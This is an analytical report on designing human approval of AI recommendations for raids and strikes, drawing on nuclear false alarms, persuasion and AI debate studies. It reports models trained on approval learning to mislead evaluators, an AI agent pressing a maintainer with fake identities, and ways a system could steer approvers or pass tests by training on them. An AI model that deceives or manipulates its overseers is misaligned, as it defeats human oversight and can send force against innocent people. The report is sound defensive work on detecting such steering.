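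Some of the misleading arguments quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer. An approver who checked such a quotation would find it in the passage word for word. The trained model's programs often passed every test the students thought of but failed others. If approvers always check the same few things, a system trained on their approvals can learn to satisfy those checks.

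Later work has weakened the study considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) and found that the model had little chance to learn to answer correctly. The training software cut the stories so short that, by their estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could no longer be answered from the text. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the story, so it could reward little except how convincing the argument sounded.

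Chandna and colleagues re-ran one of the three settings with full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Training now raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, that pattern still did not appear, though accuracy hardly rose above chance. They did not repeat the human part of the study or re-run the other two settings. Wen's team told them that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation, but the original paper does not mention shortening the stories.

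The human results still count as measurements, since those models did mislead those evaluators, but they are poor evidence that ordinary, well-run training produces such models. The correction is less reassuring for an approval loop, because a panel that reads the system's paragraph without the file is in much the same position as a reward model that scores an argument without the story. In the laboratory that was a mistake, but if the panel's decisions become the reward, the same fault is part of the loop's design.

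Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead. They write that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from users, which they distinguish from feedback from hired raters. An approver at work is more like a user than a hired rater.

The vendor should keep live approvals out of the training reward. It can instead base the reward on requests that outside investigators have already settled, and give the whole file to whoever scores the system's output. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

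### How far experiments have moved people

A system with a fixed target can learn a person's habits and exploit them. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used neural network models of how people choose to train an automated adversary, which pushed people's choices towards a pattern the researchers had set. The adversary succeeded in all three tasks they tested: choosing between options, holding back a response, and dealing with another player. Participants in these laboratory tasks read no file and made no decision about force, so the results are weak evidence about how far a system could shift an approver's decisions.

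Other experimenters have since manipulated the explanations that accompany an AI's recommendation, a setup closer to an approval screen. The manipulated explanations moved participants' decisions in the intended direction, often without participants noticing anything odd.

If the approver can question the system in a chat window, the system's conversational skill also matters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something else. The AI systems moved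 opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The advantage came largely from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. A designer could try the same limit on a system that answers an approver's questions. Some pressure on the approver would remain, since the slowed AI still did as well as the trained debaters.

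In the last experiment, which measured behaviour, AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a children's charity. But neither a donation nor a policy opinion has a correct answer that the participant could look up, so the experiments don't show whether an AI could convince someone of a false claim while that person had the file open to check. None of the experiments involved force.

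**The format of a recommendation can matter too**, though the evidence is thinner. In *The Devil You Don't Know*, a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, Hood (2023) reports two online experiments, with 103 and 157 participants who played film executives. An AI agent advised them whether to produce a film, either in words ("likely") or as a number ("75-percent probability"). For some participants, the format switched between the practice round and the real one. Hood also led some participants to feel expert and others inexpert, and only the inexpert group accepted more of the advice after a switch. In the first experiment, this result was only borderline statistically significant. It is still a reason to watch new members of an approval panel after a software update changes the screen.

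Hood also tested working intelligence analysts, but on different questions. He asked 75 imagery analysts, of whom 47 finished, to count four-door cars in blurry satellite pictures. Some saw only the AI's count, and others saw the output of six models with statistics for choosing between them. The second group made fewer errors on average (3.9 against 6.1), although their answers were no closer to the AI's count.

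The analysts who saw only the count thought they had relied on the AI more, but the measured difference in reliance was not significant. (The monograph's summary reverses the direction of these self-reports; this paragraph follows its detailed results.) Approvers' answers to a questionnaire therefore can't replace measurements of what they do.

Of these experiments, only the comparison of West Point cadets with the public used a decision resembling one about force. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. After answering, the cadets received advice from what they believed was an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702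 people of similar age and education from nine countries.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier trials, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as skill at the task, Kahn and colleagues estimate 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

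The researchers think military education may explain the gap between the public and the cadets, but they can't prove it. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. In practice rounds, the public identified 52 per cent of aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, while the cadets identified 77 per cent. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, and the statistical adjustment allows for this, though perhaps not completely.

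Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser came with a description of extensive testing, 8.5 per cent of the time against 4.6 per cent. Kahn and colleagues read this as well-calibrated trust. But the description was no guide to whether the advice was right, which was decided at random. In a real approval process the vendor would probably write the description, so the approver needs to know who did the testing and on what.

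The cadets, like the public, stuck with a wrong answer despite correct advice in about 45 per cent of the trials. This mistake can be deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the American warship Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

The experiment measured automation bias, because nobody had designed the wrong advice to exploit the cadets' weaknesses or selected the evidence they saw. The cadets' low error rate is an encouraging sign about trained officers, but it doesn't measure how well they would resist capture.

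An AI agent may also put pressure on the approver outside the display. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that an agent had used fake identities to press a software maintainer to accept code, which he rejected. His refusal alone doesn't show whether he doubted the identities or disliked the code. An approval loop can reduce this risk by requiring a known person to sign every comment that supports a request.

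### When the reading looks fine and the system could tell otherwise

A recommending system may also have information that the display does not show. In 2021 researchers at the Alignment Research Center called the problem of getting a system to report such information *eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of a camera. The footage looks fine to a person, but an AI good enough to predict the whole sequence may have had to represent the theft internally.

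An obvious approach is to train the system to answer questions, using cases in which people know the right answer. Two quite different methods would earn a perfect score on those cases:

- The system answers from its internal representation of what is in the vault.
- The system predicts what a person who saw the footage would say, and gives that answer.

The methods give different answers only when the footage would fool the person. The person also mislabels those cases, so training on human labels can't favour the honest method and may penalise it.

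The farmhouse system could fail in the same way. Suppose an insider replays old footage of an empty yard, but the system has other data, such as phone signals, that don't fit the footage. An approver asks, "Are there children in the house?" A system trained on approvers' own answers may have learned to reply with what the footage suggests, which would be wrong even if its internal calculations had picked up the mismatch.

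Reading those internal calculations directly is difficult. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small program that looks for signs of bad output in a model's internal activity. An earlier version had been almost perfect at spotting faulty code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. The probe did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' model, possibly because that model had no internal sign that its programs were wrong.

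A designer can test the system by replaying old footage and checking whether it reports that the footage conflicts with its other data. A system that doesn't report the conflict needs fixing, but even one that does may miss other kinds of tampering, so the approver still needs a way to check the house without relying on the system's answer.

### The display-swap test

The designer can find out whether a system steers its approver by holding the facts constant and changing the display. An office that does not answer to the vendor should run the test, as follows:

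1. It draws closed requests at random and retrieves the displays that the system produced at the time. The system made these before anyone picked the cases, so it cannot have behaved better for the test.
2. For each request it builds a second display from the same file, using the same template and the same number of items. It chooses the items by lottery.
3. It sends the two versions to different approvers, assigned at random, who have never seen the request.
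4. Each approver reads the evidence without the recommendation, and records a decision and a probability that the request meets the standard. Then the screen reveals the recommendation, and the approver confirms or changes the decision.

The last step, which copies the aircraft experiment, shows how often approvers abandon a correct judgement to follow bad advice, and how often they reject good advice. A designer could make this step part of everyday work, because recording a first judgement takes perhaps a minute.

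The approver's first judgement alone can't reveal capture, because the system has already chosen what he or she read before recording it. The comparison between system-chosen and random evidence is meant to measure the effect of that selection.

Random evidence is a low standard. If a file has 60 items and the display holds ten, a decisive item has only a one in six chance of appearing. A system that selects evidence to inform the approver should beat the lottery on both kinds of request, with more approvals of lawful raids and fewer of unlawful ones. A system that selects evidence to win approval will tend to increase both. Invented results for 100 lawful and 100 unlawful requests might look like this:

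| First decisions | Random evidence | System that informs | System that steers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lawful requests approved | 70 | 90 | 85 |
| Unlawful requests approved | 20 | 5 | 45 |

The second row matters most because it would let a vendor truthfully say that the steering system helps the panel approve more lawful raids than random evidence does.

The office can compare total approvals even if investigators have not established which closed requests were lawful. In the table, 130 of 200 requests are approved when the steering system chooses the evidence, and 90 when the lottery does. Since the facts are the same, the gap shows that the decisions depend on whether the system or the lottery chose the evidence. The office cannot tell whether the system's choice made the decisions better or worse until someone establishes which requests were lawful.

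Detecting a small effect takes many cases. With 100 unlawful requests in each version, the 25-point difference between 45 and 20 approvals has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. To have a four in five chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 30 per cent, the office would need about 290 unlawful requests in each version, assuming the decisions are independent. Even the smaller test requires 400 decisions, which would occupy the panel for 100 working days at four a day. Retired judges or approvers from other regions could share the work.

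If the test finds a difference, further swaps can locate its cause. One version can show the items that the system chose but replace its summary with the originals, which separates the effect of selection from that of wording. Other versions can remove a claim of extensive testing, change a number into words or limit the system's replies to 50 words. The office should change one thing at a time and repeat the main test after each important update. It should also keep the test cases from the vendor, since training on them could teach the system to pass the test without making it more honest.

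Approvers in a test know that no raid will follow and that nobody will punish them for refusing. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, adopt four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge, self-control and the motivation to do the job properly. The display-swap test mainly concerns knowledge. An approver who can see that a request is bad may still sign it if a superior is waiting. Planting test cases in live work would come closer to real conditions. Having two systems argue before a judge might bring out facts that a single system omits.

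The test also can't reveal evidence that nobody collected, such as the missing morning footage, because neither version would contain it.

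## Adding a second source of facts that fails separately

To learn what happens at the farmhouse in the morning, an approver needs another source that the same fault or curator hasn't also corrupted. The forces that watch for nuclear attack have worked on this problem for decades, and the United States has declassified some records of their failures.

### Two kinds of sensor

The American military requires two different information sources to confirm an incoming ballistic missile before it launches a retaliatory strike, a rule called "dual phenomenology", according to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. The two sources are mainly infrared satellites and radar. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the satellites detect the heat of the burning motor shortly after launch,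 and radars on the ground then track the missile as a solid object. The radars detect a missile from a submarine within minutes. They detect one from a Soviet silo, which flies for about half an hour, several minutes later.

The second source has to use different physics because each kind of sensor makes its own kind of mistake. Various things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off infrared light much like a missile's, but they don't appear on radar as an object flying towards the United States. In 1960 a radar in Greenland reported a missile attack after picking up echoes from the moon, as the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts. A second radar of the same design might have made the same mistake, but an infrared satellite would not have registered the moon as a missile launch.

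False signals were routine. In 1979, duty officers held 78 conferences about detections of possible threats to North America. Hart and Goldwater list only four incidents in 1979 and 1980 that went to the next level, which brought in more senior people. Two of those began with real objects, a falling rocket body and a Soviet training launch, and the other two began in the computers between the sensors and the screens.

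### Two false alarms in the computers

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that ran the warning computers, showed a mass missile attack. It was a test scenario that had got onto the live display, and the staff could not tell this by looking at it. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*, a set of White House papers).

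Some of the sensors also sent their data directly to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Officers there noticed the contradiction within sixty seconds. Brown wrote that they judged the warning false in under six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's own all-clear at eight minutes. By then at least ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board.

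Nobody ever fully explained the fault. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, a claim the National Security Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander wrote in a letter that months of testing could not reproduce the precise failure (Hartinger, 1980). The direct lines from the sensors still exposed the fault, so a designer who adds a second source doesn't have to foresee how the first will go wrong.

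The alarms of 1980 came from a 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages in the same format as a real warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip, in a device that prepared these messages, began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Early on 3 June, SAC's screens showed two missiles from submarines, then 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, records that 32 minutes passed before officers closed the conference on the threat. Engineers installed a program to catch any repeat, but it missed the one that came three days later.

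NORAD's own screen received its data by a different route and never showed false missiles. Before June, its staff could not see what they were sending to everyone else. NORAD later added a display of its outgoing messages, and in the meantime it switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software.

Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why officers quickly disbelieved the 1980 warning: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts had received different numbers. A curator who wanted to deceive them could have removed the last two reasons by sending every post the same plausible attack. The 1979 scenario was realistic by design. To detect a careful forgery, the officers would have had to rely on the direct lines from the sensors.

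### What Stanislav Petrov had to go on

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow on 26 September 1983 when new Soviet satellites reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected off high clouds. More than 30 computer checks confirmed the warning, and Petrov had less than ten minutes to assess it, according to the South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world*. If all the checks used the satellites' data, as seems likely, they added no independent evidence of an attack.

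A second source provides evidence about an event only after it has had a chance to detect it. Ground radar showed nothing unusual, but Physics Today notes that it would not have picked up incoming missiles until minutes later. Before then, the radar screen would have been empty with or without an attack, so it was no evidence either way.

Petrov relied on background knowledge instead. He had learned to expect a massive American first strike, and five missiles made no sense as the start of a war. He also distrusted the satellite system, whose software he helped to maintain. It had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). His judgment was good, but it depended on the false alarm showing only a few missiles. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* suggests that the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles by mistake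 if the sunlight had produced hundreds of apparent launches. Even then, a mistaken launch would have been uncertain, because Soviet planners had organised their forces mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards.

Forden writes that the Soviet Union apparently then put more satellites into a different orbit, so that at least one could always view the American missile fields without glare. A second viewing angle gives less protection against a fault in the software that interprets the pictures, if both sets of satellites use that software.

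### How shared faults add up

Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one fault or act of tampering defeats several checks at once.

Suppose that each of two sources wrongly reports a weapons store at 1 per cent of ordinary buildings. If their errors are independent, both are wrong at 0.01 per cent of buildings (1 per cent of 1 per cent). But if a tenth of each source's errors have a common cause, such as a bad entry in a register that both use, those shared errors make both sources wrong at 0.1 per cent of buildings. The remaining errors coincide by chance at about another 0.008 per cent. The total is about 0.11 per cent, roughly eleven times the rate for independent sources.

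In general, if each source is wrong at a rate e, and a share s of the faults is common to both, then

both wrong ≈ s × e + ((1 − s) × e)².

The panel's 1,000 requests could have arisen from such a process. Imagine that the system scans 70,000 ordinary buildings and 300 real weapons stores, and that only raids on real stores are lawful. It flags all 300 stores and, by mistake, 700 of the other buildings. The panel then drops every request that a second source doesn't confirm. If the second source never misses a real store, the results are:

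| Share of faults in common | Both sources wrong | Unlawful requests left | Lawful share of what is left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.01% | 7 | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.02% | 14 | 96% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.11% | 76 | 80% |
| Half | 0.50% | 352 | 46% |
| All | 1.00% | 700 | 30% |

In the first two rows, a panel with an approval threshold of 0.9 could accept everything that both sources confirm. If the sources shared a tenth of their faults, the panel would have to refuse all of it or look for more evidence.

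Better sources don't make up for shared faults. If engineers halve both error rates but a tenth of the faults are still shared, both sources are wrong together five times as often as two independent sources of the original quality. At the original error rates, adding a third source with the same shared faults lowers the chance that all the sources are wrong together only from 0.108 to 0.100 per cent.

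The formula covers only accidental failures. A curator who can alter the part both sources share can choose when they fail together and which buildings they get wrong, so the sources' ordinary error rates are of little use for estimating the risk.

Requiring both sources to agree also makes lawful operations miss more real weapons stores. If each source independently misses a tenth of them, the two together confirm only 243 of the 300. Letting either source trigger a raid alone would avoid this loss but nearly double the false reports, from 1 per cent of ordinary buildings to almost 2.

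### What two separate sources may have in common

Two reports with different letterheads can still share any of the following:

- **Sensor.** The police and the army may both describe the farmhouse from the same drone's footage.
- **Database.** Both may take the owner's name from a land register that nobody updated after the sale.
- **Fusion software.** A program may have joined Tuesday's phone signal to Friday's lorry before either analyst saw them.
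- **Base model.** Two products with different names can run on the same language model.
- **Vendor.** One company's update can change how two agencies' systems classify vehicles on the same night.
- **Network.** Two good reports can pass through one server on the way to the approver, as NORAD's warnings passed through one device.

Bybit's three signers had the last of these problems because they all looked at the same altered interface. The House bill would require a source that doesn't use AI, which would prevent the two sources from sharing a model but still allow them to depend on the same drone or register.

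Contracts and diagrams won't show every connection between the two sources. An engineer can also look for connections by putting a false owner into a copy of the land register, or a false vehicle into a copy of the drone feed, and checking whether it appears in both sources. The test should run offline, because the 1979 alarm came from test data on a live system.

### Why a second language model is a weak second source

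The second source that seems easiest to add is another company's language model, reading the same file. Both models will lack anything missing from the file, so this can't help with the school run. Even with a complete file, the models tend to make the same mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33 per cent of the time. In another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

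A buyer may not be able to guess which models are alike. A model from Google and one from a smaller company, Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Polling more models doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4 per cent, so the vote often discarded a correct answer. An approval loop would do better to require a check of the source material whenever the models disagree, though with fifteen models this would delay many sound requests.

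Models' forecasting errors overlap in a similar way. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. If the three models' errors are equally large, averaging their forecasts removes only about 15 per cent of the error variance, compared with 67 per cent for three independent forecasters. GPT-4o is an old model, but Kim and colleagues' result on accuracy gives little reason to expect newer ones to be more independent.

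The choice of models still matters. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tested four pairs of models on hard science questions. Its measure of shared wrong answers ranged from 0.021 for one pair to 0.465 for another, so a designer who has to use two models should measure candidate pairs before choosing.

None of these experiments involved raids or targets, and their figures don't fit directly into the formula above. They mostly measure how often two wrong answers match, but on a yes-or-no question two wrong answers always match. The designer needs to know how often the second model is wrong *when the first is wrong*. In the earlier example, that rate is about 11 per cent if the sources have a tenth of their faults in common, and 1 per cent if they are independent. An office can estimate the rate from closed requests that investigators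 have settled, and it shouldn't count a second model as independent until it has done so.

### Choosing a second source for a raid or strike

A missile launch is easy to confirm because it always produces both heat and a radar track. But a farmhouse with rifles in the cellar may look the same from above as one without. Another picture of the roof would only confirm that the farmhouse exists, so the second source has to address the fact in doubt, such as what the building contains or who sleeps there.

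The table gives rough judgments for the farmhouse, which an office should replace with its own records of delay and cost.

| Second source | Independence | Delay | Cost | Exposure to the same curator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to raw data | Avoids errors in summaries and fusion; same sensor | Minutes | Low, with a trained reader | Low for whoever writes the summary, high for whoever aims the sensor |
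| Another agency's sensor | Good if it works on a different principle and its data arrive unfused | Minutes if it is already watching, otherwise hours or days | Medium to high | Low for an insider or vendor, high for a ruler who commands both agencies |
| Commercial satellite imagery | Good, unless the main system already uses the same pictures | Hours to days, longer under cloud | Medium | Low if the approver's office orders it directly |
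| A person on the spot | Potentially the best, since a person can notice things no sensor records | Hours to days | High, and possibly dangerous | Depends on who picks and questions the person |

Raw data should come first because it is quick and catches many faults. The direct lines of 1979 and 1980 were a source of this kind. But an approver with two hours can't watch a week of footage, so the approver's own clerk should choose which parts to check. If the recommending system picks the clips, the approver is again relying on that system's display.

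The approver's office can order commercial satellite images without asking the agency that wants the raid, and images taken at eight in the morning might show children that a night-time drone missed. They won't show the cellar, and a week of cloud could block them until it is too late. Another agency's phone intercepts might show that a family lives there. But if one minister runs both agencies, neither is independent of that minister, even if they use different equipment.

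A person can knock on a neighbour's door or talk to the school, though the visit may warn the occupants or put the visitor in danger. The Harding Street file cited a witness at the scene, but the officer had made that person up. A witness should therefore count as a second source only after someone outside the squad has spoken to them.

For the farmhouse, the most useful combination is probably the raw footage plus one source that the requesting agency neither owns nor briefs. People assigned to argue against a raid can use that source but can't substitute for it, because without it they have only the same file to argue from.

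### When there is no time to wait

One objection is that some threats leave no time to check a second source. Missiles from a submarine could arrive in much less than the half-hour a Soviet land-based missile needed, and a kidnapper may kill a hostage while the panel waits for the clouds to clear.

In 1980, SAC required less confirmation for acts that were easy to undo. It started its bombers' engines on the basis of one doubtful source. Brown told Carter that SAC did this even when it knew the data were ambiguous, to help the aircraft survive. Hart and Goldwater defended the practice because senior civilian and military leaders would have had to oversee many more steps before any bomber left on an attack mission.

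The panel could use a similar scale. One source might be enough to keep watching the farmhouse or close the road for an hour. A daylight search could require the raw data and a second source. An armed assault at night can kill people, so it could require two sources that share neither a sensor nor a curator, with at least one recent enough to show who is inside.

How long to wait depends on how much harm the delay would do. Suppose the panel that counts a wrongful raid as nine units of harm and a wrongful refusal as one is 95 per cent sure that a raid is lawful. Approving at once carries an expected harm of 0.05 × 9, or 0.45. If the second source will settle the question, waiting carries an expected harm of 0.95 × d, where d is the harm of delaying a lawful raid. Waiting is better as long as d is below about 0.47, so even a panel this confident should wait unless delaying a lawful raid does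 nearly half as much harm as wrongly refusing it. The delay probably does that much harm if the weapons will leave tonight, but another day does very little if the store has been there since spring.

Easily reversed steps still carry some risk. On 3 June 1980, the Pentagon's duty officer called a more senior conference mainly to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The conference prompted the Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off, after NORAD had already confirmed that there was no attack. Journalists later asked whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert with one of their own, and an unnamed defence official could give no assurance that they wouldn't. A police cordon can also start the gunfight it is meant to prevent. After the June alarms, SAC told its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct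 sensor feeds before alerting the crews.

Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, argues that extra channels for sharing warning data between the United States and Russia would be more likely to raise the risk of an accidental launch than to lower it. He sees the main danger in forces that stand ready to fire on warning, because short deadlines favour a quick response and a false warning can unfold just like a real one. He would keep all the missiles at low readiness instead. His argument is about nuclear forces, but it is a useful caution for anyone who adds a second source and then uses it to justify a shorter deadline. If posting officers around the farmhouse gives the panel an extra day, that day may be worth more than another sensor.

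In some emergencies, the panel will still have to act on one source. The curator shouldn't declare these emergencies, because a curator with that power would soon call every awkward request urgent. The check can also continue while the team is on the road, with an order to turn back if the second source contradicts the first. If the team arrives before the check is finished, the office should still finish it and keep count of how many emergencies were real.

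## Appointing someone to argue against the recommendation

A second source of facts helps only if somebody searches it for what the curator left out. The panel has two hours per request and cannot search an archive it has never seen. The panel could appoint an *opponent*, who would have the same access to the evidence as the curator and make the best case for refusing the raid. Courts give a defendant a lawyer for much the same reason. But a judge usually signs a search warrant after hearing only the police, because telling the occupants would spoil the search. An opponent who works for the panel can argue against the raid without warning anyone in the farmhouse.

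### How two persuaders correct each other

A lone curator facing a panel with a threshold of 0.5 gets 600 approvals by making 300 unlawful requests look like the 300 lawful ones. Suppose an opponent who wants as many refusals as possible can now add evidence. He can cut approvals from 600 to ten by proving that ten of the requests are lawful, without exposing any unlawful ones. The panel approves those ten, but only 290 of the other 590 are lawful, just over 49 per cent, so it refuses them all.

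This opponent manipulates the panel as much as the curator did, and he has blocked 290 lawful raids. But the curator can respond by proving that those 290 are lawful too, and no honest evidence can then make the panel doubt them. The opponent gains by splitting any group of lawful and unlawful requests that the panel would approve, and the curator gains by splitting any such group that it would refuse. They therefore stop only when the panel can tell every lawful request from every unlawful one. The panel then approves the 300 lawful requests and refuses the 700 unlawful ones, which neither presenter was aiming for.

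In the model in *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017), a presenter can add to what the audience learns but can't take back what a rival has shown. The paper identifies a condition under which competing presenters reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded, whatever each of them wants. Roughly, each presenter acting alone must be able to make the display more informative in any way the evidence allows. Without that condition, competition can increase or reduce what the audience learns.

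The condition can fail when the presenters hold different pieces of evidence. Suppose the curator has undated footage of the farmhouse, and the opponent has only the flight log that would date it. Neither piece means much without the other. If each presenter expects the other to stay silent, neither gains by showing his piece, even if both would like the panel to know the truth. An opponent with access to the whole archive can show both pieces himself, so giving him a separate set of documents is a poor substitute for equal access.

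"At least as much" includes the case where adding an opponent improves nothing. If the curator and the opponent both want the raid approved, they can agree on the display that one of them would have chosen alone. A ruler can arrange this by appointing an opponent who favors the raid.

In slides on the same work, Gentzkow and Kamenica note that political and legal thinkers have long held that competition between persuaders informs the audience, as in an adversarial court. A laboratory experiment by Wu and Ye, also titled *Competition in Persuasion*, gives this view some support. It compared one sender with two competing senders who revealed information publicly, one after the other. The two revealed more in total than the one did, and the sender who went first relied less on vague signals.

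### Judges who could not read the story

The theory assumes that the audience draws the right conclusion from whatever it sees. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether real people do. Each judge chose between two answers to a hard question about a science-fiction story they could not read. In one version, a single adviser who had read the story argued for an answer assigned by chance, and so was wrong half the time. In the other, two advisers defended opposite answers. Most of the participants were competitive student debaters at New York University.

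Judges chose correctly 74 per cent of the time with one adviser and 84 per cent with two. Lone advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge in 40 per cent of cases. In about half of the wrong verdicts with one adviser, the adviser was hiding the key evidence and the judge failed to draw it out. An approver who questions a curator has the same difficulty, because it is hard to ask for a document without knowing that it exists.

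The advisers could include short quotations, which software highlighted so the judge knew they were word for word. Lone advisers quoted more per round than debaters did. Michael and his co-authors suggest that a judge gives little weight to a lone adviser's claims without evidence, but finds a claim more believable when a well-informed rival can't refute it.

When GPT-4 replaced the advisers, having a second adviser gave no benefit. The model repeated quotations it had already used, rarely engaged with the other adviser's points and was bad at defending wrong answers.

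A few months later, AI advisers did better in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which used stories of the same kind, a stronger model (GPT-4-Turbo) and software that picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts. Human judges were right 78 per cent of the time with one adviser and 88 per cent with two debating each other. For AI judges, the figures were 54 and 76 per cent. Making the advisers more persuasive made AI judges more accurate when two debated, but less accurate when one advised alone. If recommending systems keep getting more persuasive, an approver who hears only one of them will probably have more need of someone to argue against it.

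The quotations mattered a good deal. A program compared each one with the story and marked it as verified if it matched, and the judge had instructions to trust only verified quotations. Khan and colleagues then varied what the advisers could offer an AI judge. Its accuracy fell when they could only argue, and rose well above the usual level when they could only quote, because free argument helped the adviser with the wrong answer. They warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest adviser could invent a different story. On an approval screen, the equivalent of a verified quotation is a link to a signed original record. The opponent's objection should start with those links and keep the commentary short.

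### What later experiments add

These results are now old, and both experiments used fiction, about which the judges had no prior opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested factual claims about COVID-19, on which people had strong views. The judges were 34 people with mainstream beliefs and 34 sceptics. When a judge started with the right answer and a lone adviser argued for the wrong one, the judge gave up the right answer about half the time. Judges did better overall with two advisers, but the advantage among sceptics was too small to rule out chance.

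Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked 507 people about little-known scientific and technical developments. Hearing a debate raised accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent, while hearing a single adviser left it almost unchanged. The real gain was probably smaller, because the people who heard a debate started well below the 50 per cent that guessing would achieve. They finished about nine points ahead of those who heard one adviser, but judging by the percentages, each group had only about 80 to 90 people, so that gap could easily be luck.

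| Experiment | Advisers | Judges right with one adviser | Judges right with two |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 58% |

In all of these experiments, the lone adviser was wrong half the time. A real recommending system may be right more often, and its users expect it to be. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that the model was correct most of the time but not always. In one of their studies, half of the 192 participants read arguments for both answers before talking to the model. Reading these arguments gave no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. That could still be worthwhile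 for a panel that counts a wrongful raid as nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, since the system's wrong recommendations are the ones that send police to the wrong house.

**Results with AI judges are mixed.** Carro's team found that debate helped one model, GPT-5.2, but gave no comparable gain in most settings and sometimes reduced accuracy. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that AI judges that debated one another did no better than the strongest judge alone. The presence of an opponent is therefore not enough reason to assume that a model can replace the panel.

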